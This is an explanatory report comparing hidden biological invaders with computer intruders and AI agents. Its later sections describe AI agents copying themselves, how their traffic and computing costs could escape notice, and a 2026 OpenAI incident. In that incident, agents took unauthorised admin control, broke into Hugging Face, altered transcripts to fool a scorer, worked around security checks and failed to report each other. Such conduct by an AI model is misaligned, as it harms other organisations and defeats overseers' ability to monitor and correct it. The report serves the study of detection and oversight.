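They then tested whether chance could explain the pattern. They counted how often at least one square had catches in two successive capture years, and compared the result with 999 simulations in which flies arrived at random among the squares where any had ever been caught. In Los Angeles, random arrival would have produced this much repetition less than once in 1,000 tries for the oriental and Mexican fruit flies, and about seven times in 1,000 for the medfly.

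This test assumes that all the squares are equally suitable and equally well trapped, a weakness that Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. A neighbourhood with many fruit trees, travellers and traps would catch flies repeatedly even if every fly had just arrived. The test therefore counts against random arrival, but not against repeated arrival in the same favourable places.

Searchers also found thousands of larvae, including 3,884 medfly larvae. The larvae prove that flies had bred in California, but not that a population was established there, because a newly arrived female can lay eggs too.

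The comparison with other regions is harder to reconcile with the idea that California's flies are new arrivals. California's ports account for less than 20 per cent of the insects that inspectors intercept in the American states at risk, so if new arrivals explained the catches, the other states should together have more flies than California. Most have had none. At Paris's international airport, inspectors intercepted more than 700 fruit flies between 2007 and 2009, from nine species not established in Europe. Yet only one new tropical species had turned up around the Mediterranean in a century. Interceptions are an imperfect guide to arrivals because they leave out the flies that get past inspectors.

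Carey told UC Davis that the findings "definitively" rebutted the idea of repeated introductions. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, that some species may have settled but also arrived several times.

#### The case for repeated arrivals

Gutierrez, Ponti and Gilioli (2014) replied in *Comments on the concept of ultra-low, cryptic tropical fruit fly populations* that the pattern of repeat catches cannot confirm that flies have settled, because growing trade could keep bringing flies to the same areas. They also asked why the medfly, if it had settled, had not built up measurable, continuous populations in more than 35 years, even though the olive fly had spread widely. Their model, based on how temperature affects the medfly's life cycle, predicts that its range is limited to coastal southern California and that it is unlikely to settle around San Francisco Bay.

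Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey objected that the range this model predicts does not match where medflies have turned up. Their objection depends on the assumption that the flies found outside the range were residents, which is the point in dispute.

Genetics has not settled the question. Gutierrez and colleagues cite a 2002 study of medfly DNA as evidence of multiple introductions, while Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of continuous populations. The study's title mentions evidence for both, and both explanations may well be true.

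Other critics point to the size of the search. California keeps more than 94,000 traps and moves them every four to six weeks to sample over 300,000 properties a year, according to McInnis, Hendrichs and colleagues (2017), in *Can Polyphagous Invasive Tephritid Pest Populations Escape Detection for Years*. They also cite an analysis of 211 programmes against fruit flies in 31 countries, of which only about 7 per cent failed. But if programmes can declare success while a few flies survive undetected, some of the successes may be failures that nobody noticed, which would make the figure weaker evidence for their case.

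*The failure of success* (Zhao, Hui and colleagues, 2019) reports that officials had declared the oriental fruit fly eradicated from some part of California 564 times since 1960. The fly reappeared in a later year in 53.6 per cent of the 166 map squares where it had been found, after gaps of up to 26 years.

#### What the model adds to the dispute

So many traps would soon detect a fruit fly population that grew freely. For flies to persist unseen for years, births and deaths must nearly balance at very low numbers. Critics think this is improbable where fruit is plentiful and the climate suits the flies, because new arrivals should either die out or multiply until a trap catches some. Carey's side thinks that a population in an unfamiliar climate may grow slowly at first, and that eradication campaigns keep its numbers low without eliminating it.

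Lux (2018), in *Individual-Based Modeling Approach to Assessment of the Impacts of Landscape Complexity*, simulated the release of 100 female medflies into a square kilometre with four traps, with 15 runs for each of five landscapes, from farmland to a heavily built-up area. The simulated climate was like that of Crete. In runs where the traps caught a fly, the first catch came after four to eight months on average. In 7 to 33 per cent of runs, depending on the landscape, the traps caught none in two years, although some of those populations had died out by then.

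These results support the idea that a population can stay hidden for a year or two, which is longer than many critics allow, but they give much less support to decades. In the four urban landscapes, about 75 females were present on average at the first catch, which came after about six months. If numbers hold steady, the time to first catch is inversely proportional to population size. To have an even chance of going ten years without a catch, a population would therefore have to average only about four females in the whole trapped area, and one that small would be unlikely to survive for a decade.

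This estimate is rough and depends heavily on trap density. Lux's figure of four traps per square kilometre is close to the highest density that McInnis and colleagues report for California. At the lowest density they report, about a sixtieth of the highest, some 200 females could escape notice for just as long. Long gaps are therefore plausible where traps are sparse, but hard to believe where traps are densest, which is also where officials expect the most arrivals. They are even harder to believe for the oriental fruit fly, because its lure can draw males from about a kilometre away.

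But most of the gaps are short. Of the 487 recurrences that Zhao and colleagues counted, 162 came in the year after the previous detection and another 192 after gaps of one to four years. Only 39 followed gaps of more than ten years. A small resident population could explain many of the short gaps, while new arrivals better explain most of the long ones. As Lux notes, both sides rely largely on indirect evidence, since nobody can run a field experiment on a population too small to find.

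Most specialists still side with the critics. Kean, Manoukis and Dominiak (2023) write in *Review of surveillance systems for tephritid fruit fly threats* that the permanent presence of breeding populations of flies other than the olive fly is "not generally accepted". They report that most researchers and authorities think flies arrive often but fail to persist because of trapping and the response to it. Carey still disagreed in 2024, when he warned in a seminar (announced in UC Davis' *Mediterranean Fruit Fly*) that the invasions were "reaching critical mass".

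California had just been through its largest outbreak on record. Detections rose from 109 in 2022 to 957 in the 2023 season, according to the trade publication Agri-Pulse. Officials later announced that they had eradicated the flies, and new quarantines followed the next year. A surge of arrivals or an unusually good year for resident flies could have caused the outbreak, and the number of catches alone is not enough to tell which.

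## Do living invaders ever avoid the searcher?

The calculations for water fleas and fruit flies assumed that people have a fixed chance of finding each individual and that searching doesn't change the animals. These assumptions are reasonable for a clam in the mud, but some rats and weeds hide in response to a search, as people and AI agents can.

### One rat on a small island

In November 2004 James Russell, a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, and his colleagues released a single male Norway rat on Motuhoropapa, an uninhabited New Zealand island of 9.5 hectares. They wanted to know whether the methods that clear an island of many rats would also catch one newcomer. Norway rats had reinvaded Motuhoropapa's island group six times between 1981 and 2002, and it had been free of them since. The researchers reported the result in *Nature* in 2005.

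The project's press release, Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005), reports that the team followed the radio-collared rat for four weeks before trying to catch it. Traps, baits and trained dogs then all failed, and the team lost the radio signal after ten weeks. Signs of a rat later appeared on Otata, an island 400 metres away across open sea, and DNA from droppings there matched a sample taken before the release. A trap baited with fresh penguin meat caught the rat 18 weeks after its release.

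Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008), in *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats*, count 85 days from the start of the hunt to the capture. Adding the weeks of tracking gives 15 or 16 weeks, not 18. On either count, people who knew there was exactly one rat and could follow its signal for part of the time needed about three months to catch it.

The rat may have been lucky. The team released 15 more males on three islands between 2001 and 2006, though some died on release or lost their collars. They count 13 rats as successfully released, including the first, and caught about half of them within two weeks. When the first rat is excluded, the capture times are consistent with a constant daily chance of capture, as the simple model assumes. If traps catch half of the remaining rats every two weeks, about one rat in 67 will still be free after 85 days. Among 13 rats, the chance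 that at least one lasts that long is about 18 per cent, so the first rat's escape is weak evidence of avoidance. But a dozen capture times are too few to rule out that some rats were much warier than others.

### Fear of new objects and fear of traps

The rats' behavior near the devices is better evidence of avoidance. On the two smaller islands, most rats explored the whole island within a week, so they had almost certainly come across the traps. They readily ate peanut butter smeared on tree trunks but avoided the traps and detection devices, which suggests they were wary of the devices rather than the bait. One rat evaded the 17 traps on Motuhoropapa and died only after eating poison the team had put in these smears. It had gained a third of its body weight in 49 days. An island without other rats has plenty of food, so a newcomer has little reason to enter an unfamiliar device to get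 it.

Biologists call the avoidance of an unfamiliar object in a familiar place neophobia. *Review of rat invasion biology* (Russell, Towns and Clout, 2008) reports that it can last for days or weeks, and that some rats never overcome it during an eradication campaign. A rat may avoid a new box whether or not there is a trap inside, so neophobia does not depend on being hunted. But it is not quite passive either, because the rat is responding to the object put out to detect it. Neophobia may also be partly a result of past searches. Rats that live away from people may be less neophobic than town rats because nobody has tried to poison them for generations, although the review says this needs more study.

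Trap-shyness is different because the animal learns it by being caught. The team had caught every rat in the release experiments in a live trap, so Russell and colleagues accept that some aversion to traps was unavoidable. This is a serious limitation. A rat that swims ashore by itself may never have seen a trap, so the experiments may exaggerate how wary it would be.

Neophobia makes the timing of a search matter. Everything is unfamiliar to a rat when it first lands, so a trap that is already there seems to bother it less than one that appears after it has settled in. The researchers found that permanent traps worked better than an emergency response, although they tested an emergency response alone on only two rats, one of which left the island before the response began. Russell, Clout and Towns (2007) warn in *Early Detection and Eradication of Invading Rats* that dense grids of bait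 stations can provoke neophobia. More equipment can therefore make a search less effective, whereas in the simple model more searching always leads to earlier discovery.

### Why the last survivors are hard to find

Hunters often report that the last animals in an eradication campaign have learned to hide. Project Isabela, which removed feral goats from islands in the Galápagos, is a well-known example. In a Radiolab account reprinted by National Geographic, a project member recalled that shooting from helicopters removed 90 per cent of the goats on Isabela island in under a year. The remaining goats then became "educated" and started hiding, and the helicopters flew around without finding any.

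The effort spent on the project does not show whether the goats learned to avoid hunters. Linda Cayot, who helped to run it, says in Modern Farmer's *Exterminating the Goats of Galapagos* (2013) that the last 5 per cent took as much effort as the first 95. But effort could have risen even more steeply simply because the goats became rare. Suppose that each day of hunting kills the same fraction of the remaining goats. Going from 100,000 goats to 5,000 divides their number by 20, while going from 5,000 to one divides it by 5,000. The second task would take nearly three times as long (ln 5,000 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 2.8), even if no goat ever changed its behaviour. The hunters also changed their methods, releasing "Judas goats" whose company attracted the survivors, and this probably reduced the effort needed.

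Hunting can also make the average survivor harder to find even if no goat learns anything. If 900 bold goats each have a 50 per cent chance of being shot in any sweep, and 100 shy ones each have a 5 per cent chance, the average chance is 45.5 per cent at the start. After five sweeps, about 28 bold goats and 77 shy ones remain. The average chance has fallen to about 17 per cent, so it would look to the hunters as though the goats had learned.

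Tracking known individuals helps to separate these explanations. The brown treesnake reached Guam after the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. In a study described in the Ecological Society of America's *New Study Provides Insights for Detecting the Invasive Brown Treesnake* (2020), one team searched for snakes by eye while another located radio-tagged snakes in the same area. Comparing the results showed which snakes the searchers had missed and where those snakes were. The researchers concluded that detection rates were low mainly because of the snakes' behavior, not a lack of skill among the searchers.

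However, behaviour that makes an animal hard to find may not be a response to the search. *Brown treesnake (Boiga irregularis) trappability* (2008) found that snakes that were heavy for their length moved less and were harder to trap. A well-fed snake probably has less need to travel or investigate a trap. Trapping would then tend to leave well-fed snakes behind, much as hunting leaves behind the shy goats in the example. The evidence for learned avoidance is therefore better for rats than for goats or snakes, though it comes partly from rats that had already been caught once.

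### The weed that came to look like rice

Sorting of this kind lasts longer when the survivors pass on the traits that saved them. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeding makes weeds look more like crops. Farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, so those that resemble the crop leave more seed, and the resemblance improves over many generations. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry. The resemblance between North America's native and foreign reeds, by contrast, is accidental.

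A small advantage in escaping weeders is enough to make mimics common if it persists. Suppose one weed in a million resembles the crop, its offspring inherit the resemblance, and weeders miss such plants twice as often as ordinary weeds. The ratio of mimics to ordinary weeds then doubles every generation, and mimics make up half the population after about 20 generations. If weeders miss the mimics only 1 per cent more often, the same change takes nearly 1,400 generations. Real mimicry takes longer when it involves several traits that have to arise separately.

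The best genetic evidence comes from barnyard grass, a common weed of rice fields. For a study published in 2019, a team led by Longjiang Fan of Zhejiang University sequenced the genomes of 328 plants from the Yangtze basin, according to the university's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019). Barnyard grass on dry farmland usually sprawls and has red or purple stem bases. In paddies, many plants grow upright with green stem bases and compact leaves, and farmers have trouble telling them from rice, particularly at the seedling stage.

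The team had to check whether these differences were inherited or just an effect of growing in a paddy. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by one of the researchers, describes how they grew more than 800 samples from across China in an experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each, and repeated the experiment in 2018 with about 250 of them. Plants raised in the same field still differed in how closely they resembled rice.

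Genetic evidence suggests that the mimics split from the ordinary form about 1,000 years ago. The mimics are less genetically varied, as one would expect if they descend from the few plants that escaped weeding. A small founding population could also have reduced their variety, but it would have done so across the whole genome. The researchers found additional signs of selection in particular regions, including one that contains *LAZY1*, a gene that controls how widely a grass spreads its stems. Selection for an upright shape is therefore a more convincing explanation than a founding accident alone.

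The genomes don't show what caused the selection, so the case for hand-weeding rests on history and geography. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* notes that the split coincides roughly with the Song dynasty, when the population of the Yangtze basin was growing quickly and a fast-maturing rice allowed two harvests a year. Farmers may have weeded more thoroughly as a result, but nobody has measured how much they weeded. The mimic has also never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States, although ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there. Kenneth Olsen, one of the study's researchers, suspects this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand. That would fit the hand-weeding hypothesis, but farming in the two regions differs in many other ways.

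The searcher that selects for mimics can be a sorting process instead of a person. McElroy (2014), in *Vavilovian Mimicry*, describes a form of vetch that grows among lentils and has flat seeds like theirs, unlike the round seeds of ordinary vetch. People separate seeds by machine or by winnowing, so the flat seeds stay with the lentils and farmers sow them again the next year. When researchers crossed the two forms of vetch, about three in four second-generation plants had round seeds, the ratio expected when a single gene controls a trait. A mimic can therefore need very little genetic change if seeds are sorted by only one feature.

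McElroy also counts herbicide resistance as mimicry, because the chemical no longer affects the weed and the crop differently. That definition is too broad to be useful here, since a farmer can still see a resistant weed. Camera-guided weeding machines are a closer parallel. In GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, the weed scientist Guy Coleman argues that if hand-weeding led to mimicry, algorithms could too. This is still a prediction, but a reasonable one, because a camera that repeatedly misses the same kind of plant lets those plants set seed.

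### How avoidance differs from deliberate concealment

Trap-shy rats and rice-like weeds, like an AI agent that conceals its actions, are harder to detect because people have searched for them. An empty trap or a clean-looking field is therefore weaker evidence of absence than a failed search for a clam, which doesn't evade searchers. Repeating the same search may tell us little more.

But neither the rats nor the weeds appear to represent who is looking for them or what that person would notice. The rat that evaded the traps on Motuhoropapa ate poison laid by the same people. Galápagos goats that hid from helicopters still joined the Judas goats. These animals avoided a particular object or noise, and a change of method got around that. A rat that fears box traps will presumably avoid one even if nobody ever checks it. Deliberate concealment can instead depend on the observer. An AI agent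 that expects a monitor to read its transcript could leave something out of it, then act differently where it expects no monitoring.

These invaders also show little sign of passing on methods of avoidance to one another. Norway rats invaded Frégate Island in the Seychelles in 1995, and Russell and colleagues report that the young born there were less wary of new things than the adult female that arrived, so they did not simply adopt her wariness. Weeds pass on their resemblance only through seed. An AI agent, by contrast, can write down a method that other agents can use immediately.

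Rats, barnyard grass and AI agents also differ in how quickly they can get better at avoiding detection. A rat can become trap-shy after a single capture, but what it learns covers only what it has experienced and is lost when it dies. Barnyard grass passes its disguise to the next generation, but the disguise can improve only when new seedlings survive a weeding, which happens at most a few times a year. An AI agent can try several ways of avoiding a monitor and learn from the results within hours, if it can tell which ones worked.

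## How do intruders hide inside compromised computers, and for how long?

Unlike trap-shy rats and rice-like weeds, people who break into computer systems know that a security team may be looking for them, and many plan ways to avoid being found. Their break-ins provide the nearest thing to a measured record of deliberate concealment inside computers, because investigators estimate dwell time, the number of days each intruder goes undetected.

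### How long intruders last

The best-known dwell times come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Fixed Intel, a site that summarises security news, gives medians of 146 days for 2015 and 10 for 2023, so the recent rise is small compared with the earlier fall.

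Some intruders last far longer than the overall median of 14 days. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. Luck alone cannot explain this. If every intruder had the same chance of discovery each day, half of those remaining would be discovered every 14 days, and only about one in 420 would last 122 days.

How long intruders stay hidden depends mainly on what they want. Spies want to stay, whereas many criminals want to finish before anyone reacts. Often one gang breaks in and passes its access to another. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

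Victims sometimes learn of an intrusion from an outsider, such as the police or a security company. Sometimes the intruder tells them, especially in ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment.

| Who first revealed the intrusion, 2025 | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The intruder | 14% | 44% |

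Victims made a larger share of the discoveries than in 2024, when they and outsiders each made 43 per cent. The median dwell time was nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider did.

### Volt Typhoon and other long stays

In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state (CISA, 2024). The group had broken into water, transport, energy and communications systems. According to Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024), the group controlled some victims' surveillance cameras and could have disrupted critical energy and water controls.

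CISA and its partners had seen "indications" that the group kept its access to some victims for at least five years, about 130 times Mandiant's latest median. The figure is a poor guide to a typical stay because it covers only some victims and the evidence is indirect, but it shows that skilled intruders can remain for years inside systems that a government considers critical.

Volt Typhoon is not the only such case. BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets intruders back into a network, went undetected for an average of 393 days in the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Intruders put it on equipment that cannot run standard security software. They chose this equipment because it was unwatched, whereas a clam can end up in an unsearched part of a lake by chance.

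### Passing as ordinary work

An intruder who has to work on monitored computers can still try to pass as a legitimate user. Volt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen administrators' credentials and on tools already installed on its victims' computers, a practice that security specialists call "living off the land". Software that looks for foreign programs therefore finds little, and each command is one that a real administrator might give.

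A security team can identify an account correctly and still miss the intruder using it, much as botanists missed the foreign reeds in North America. The case of the North Korean workers is even closer to that of the reeds, because the employer issued the account to them. Behaviour that does not fit the account's owner, such as logging in to machines the owner never uses, may give an intruder away. But an intruder can study the owner's habits and copy them.

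Other intruders want the computer's processing power more than its data. People mine some cryptocurrencies by having computers carry out huge numbers of calculations in return for new coins. An intruder who mines on a compromised computer keeps the coins while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. Mining always uses the processor. Heavier use earns more but slows the machine and raises the owner's bills, so an intruder who wants to stay has an incentive to use less.

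Unauthorized computing is easiest to overlook where there is already a lot of legitimate computing. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 processors, and 600 to 700 are busy at any time on a normal day. An intruder who used two of them would not visibly change the total, but the intruder's jobs would stand out on a list that matched every running job to the person who requested it. Detection therefore depends more on whether the owner keeps such a list than on how much computing the intruder uses.

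Cryptocurrency mining is probably the best human precedent for a hidden AI agent, because both need a lot of computing for as long as they operate. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental AI agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission.

### What the figures leave out

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody discovered. The 2025 median therefore excludes an intruder who got in five years ago and is still hidden, as well as one who left unnoticed. Mandiant also counts only the cases it investigated, and organisations that hire investigators may differ from those that don't.

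Even a perfect record of discovered intrusions would describe past cases better than it would describe the intruders inside systems today. Suppose people discover 100 intrusions a year, 90 lasting 14 days and ten lasting 393. The median is 14 days, but on an average day three or four of the short intrusions are under way and about 11 of the long ones, so the long ones make up about three quarters of the total.

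Extortion also lowers the median dwell time, because a criminal who sends a ransom note deliberately ends the dwell time. An intruder who only wants to keep access has no reason to send one. When a ransom note reveals the intrusion, a short dwell time is weak evidence of how well the victim was searching. The long fall in the median since 2015 may therefore partly reflect the growth of ransomware as well as better security.

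The longest intrusions are also the hardest to date. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they cannot look up how somebody got in 393 days earlier. Some intruders also delete logs. Kontou and colleagues could date the water flea's arrival because its spines were still in the lake mud, but investigators of computer intrusions often find that the logs they need are gone.

### What a running model needs

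Nearly all of this record concerns human intruders. Mandiant saw attackers using AI tools in 2025 but attributed the vast majority of successful break-ins to ordinary human and organisational failures. An AI agent could use the same stolen accounts and installed tools as a human intruder, but it would also need a computer somewhere to run its model. A human intruder does the thinking outside the victim's network and uses none of the network's computing power for it.

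Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed the RepliBench tests, divide replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting them up on a computer, and staying there for a long time. Each part tends to leave traces. Obtaining resources involves payments or thefts, moving the weights produces network traffic, and running the model loads the processors for as long as the agent stays.

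Running a copied model takes substantial resources. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied between machines has about 119 gigabytes of weights and runs on two H100s, which are powerful Nvidia processors. Renting the pair costs $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 for a full year. At full load they can draw up to about 1.4 kilowatts, as much as a small electric heater. The smaller models in the same study need only one A100, an older processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year.

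A copy of an agent that is not running needs only disk space, much as the resting eggs of the spiny water flea can lie in the mud until conditions improve. But a stored file cannot act until another program starts it, so an agent has to use processor time and memory to pursue a goal.

The small models in Anthropic's October tests need much less. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider whether such models could run on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. One small model set itself up on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They think a population on such devices might take days to double.

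The hardware remains a serious constraint. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, 15 TV boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many thousands to complete a task. The only downloadable model that completed Anthropic's replication test without help from a stronger one takes up more than a terabyte. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the target machines. So a model small enough to run on such devices is not yet capable enough to spread by itself.

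An agent could avoid most of these difficulties by using someone else's model. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's warning about agents that steal credentials for commercial AI services. Such an agent would not need to move weights or run a model on the machines it had broken into. But the AI company would process every request and could close the account, giving defenders a central way to shut the agent down that they lack with self-hosted copies. The account's owner might also notice unexpected charges.

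### Would anyone notice the copies?

In its rogue replication scenario, METR argued that AI agents with enough skill in computer security could spread their computing over many separate places, and that the authorities could not practically find all of it. It reasoned that the agents could work in dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own machines and security arrangements, so that finding one cell would not lead investigators to the next. This is plausible because criminal hacking networks have often survived well-funded efforts to eliminate them, though such networks can rely on people with money, homes and sometimes a friendly government.

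Security specialists reply that copying so much data would get the agents detected. Jamieson O'Reilly made this point about Palisade's tests, and the experts who spoke to Live Science agreed, at least for monitored company networks. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence added that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate themselves.

The faster an agent copies itself, the more noticeable its traffic is. Sending 119 gigabytes in half an hour takes about 530 megabits a second, which would stand out in most offices. Spread over 14 days, the same transfer would take less than one megabit a second, about as much as a video call. But a population that needed a fortnight for each copy could double only about twice a month. TechRadar reports that Anthropic sees this trade-off between stealth and speed as an advantage for defenders. The advantage is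 limited, because doubling every fortnight is still very fast compared with most biological invasions.

How noticeable the copying is also depends on where it happens. A transfer of 119 gigabytes would stand out at a dentist's office but not at an AI company. In the Palisade experiments, Air and colleagues found no fixed pattern in how the agents moved the files or set up the copies, so a security team could not rely on one signature. Few households monitor their networks, although an internet provider might notice if an internet-connected oven downloaded several gigabytes.

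The objection about traffic is weakest if the agents rent their computers. Cloud customers often load large models onto rented processors, so agents that did the same would look like customers. Their weak point would be the need for money. At the prices above, running a thousand copies of the larger model would cost $44 million to $70 million a year, which the agents would have to earn or steal and then pay through accounts in somebody's name. Using stolen computers would avoid the rent, but their owners may notice.

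A large population is also harder to keep secret than a single intruder. Suppose 100 copies each have a constant and independent chance of discovery, with a median dwell time of 14 days. There is then an even chance that somebody finds at least one within three and a half hours. Even if each copy had the 122-day median of Mandiant's espionage cases, the first discovery would probably come within a day or two. METR's claim could still hold, because it requires only that finding one copy does not help investigators find the rest. That is hard to achieve when the copies share the same weights and are likely to make similar choices.

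On present evidence, the specialists are probably right about large models on well-monitored company networks. Their objection is much weaker for rented machines and unwatched devices, where nobody has tested METR's claim. Several of them worry more about people. Watkins thinks the nearer danger is criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports a similar view from Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who expects AI to change the economics of attacks more than it creates something new. If they are right, the first hidden agents to last for months may have human operators who pay for the computers and choose where to hide them.

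## What have AI agents concealed, and how long did it go unnoticed?

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems without being told to, though people carry out nearly all known computer break-ins. Other agents left thousands of messages for one another on websites where nobody intended them to write. Investigators have since dated many of these events, so the time they went unnoticed can be compared with the agents' efforts to hide them.

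A long delay in noticing an AI agent's misconduct does not show that the agent hid it. One experimental agent mined cryptocurrency without permission, which broke a rule but was not in itself an attempt to avoid notice. Even when an agent deliberately conceals its misconduct, the concealment explains the delay only if it deceived someone who would otherwise have reported it.

### Ten weeks of signals at OpenAI

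The best-documented incident began while OpenAI was training new models. On 12 May, an agent could not get a file its task required, so it left a note asking for the file on an internal service that supplied agents with software. OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, but the next day others began to find such notes and write their own, and the service became an improvised message board. These dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

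Agents had been writing files to the service since at least 20 April but, like the clam off the Po delta, they arrived before they became established. The date of the first message is the more useful starting point, because a stray file does not bring agents together.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' improvised message board several times. Around 26 May, when agents first got unauthorised internet access, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of that access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found agents there using the board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the software service the day before, and they kept it until their traffic brought the service down late on 4 July.

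After another alert on 5 July, responders this time discovered that agents had taken control of the service, and they shut it down and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although one team had seen it in May and other responders had identified it eight days earlier.

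OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of this activity while the first board existed, so erasing the messages did not remove the model's tendency to look for other agents and write to them.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, about two days after they got in, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

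OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was about unusual activity on its internal systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

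Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model and had regained administrator access with material that the earlier agents had left in storage. The resting eggs of the spiny water flea have a similar effect, since they can produce a new population after the first has gone.

Somebody at OpenAI noticed the message board after about 14 days, but the people able to stop the activity took 69 days to understand what was happening. So most of the delay arose because what some staff had noticed did not reach, or did not alarm, those who could act. The victim of the break-in noticed it within about two days, while OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its agents. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

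### Hiding from a scorer that did not exist

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where they had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the July message board.

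They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were posting, so the number had doubled about every half hour. It grew because agents that were already running found the board, not because agents copied themselves.

In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut, which gave them a reason to alter records.

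Many agents therefore looked for ways to make their transcripts look honest. At least a fifth of the agents examined showed a clear interest in tampering. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, recorded actions that did not match what the agent had done. Wijk and colleagues found that all the alterations they identified were small, obvious tests of the technique, and they found no agent that had managed to erase something already in its transcript.

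Whenever the agents gave a reason for altering their transcripts, it was to deceive an automated scorer, never people. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

The agents' behavior still counts as deliberate concealment because they had a particular observer in mind. They worked out from a document who might be watching and what that observer would look for, whereas the rats on Motuhoropapa avoided objects they had already met. The agents were wrong about the observer, but another agent could use the same kind of reasoning to identify a real one.

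The agents discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning. This suggests they were not trying to fool people, who could also read that reasoning. However, one agent wrote that its thoughts might not be logged, so some of this openness may have come from a mistaken belief about what OpenAI recorded.

#### Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?

OpenAI had agreed that the inquiry would answer this question. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's, but only very rarely and weakly about how to avoid detection by people.

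Most of the evasion was short-sighted. Agents worked around checks because the checks blocked their next step. The clearest attempts to mislead people were at Hugging Face, where agents gave harmful material innocent-sounding descriptions that an employee might read. One agent also considered keeping a method from the other agents, apparently because heavy use might prompt someone to fix the weakness it exploited.

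The agents did not report one another either. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents tried. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they saw no way to do it. Staying silent is different from hiding, but a report could have alerted OpenAI to the attack sooner.

The distinction between machines and people is more useful for understanding the agents' motives than the effect of what they did. OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July because an automated system had alerted them. An agent that gets past a check only to take its next step may also prevent such an alert, leaving people unaware of what it did even though it never reasoned about them.

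OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents had tried to thwart human reviewers. It also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered records in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one Wijk and colleagues received.

The inquiry had serious limits. The investigators could not read so many long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They accept that it may have missed subtle tampering or misled them. OpenAI also set the inquiry's scope. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought the inquiry's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

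The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence dating from 7 July or later, and excluded OpenAI's own handling of the incident. It is therefore good evidence of why the agents acted as they did in July. OpenAI's own account is the main evidence of why the company failed to act on the signals of May and June.

### The messages on a German wiki

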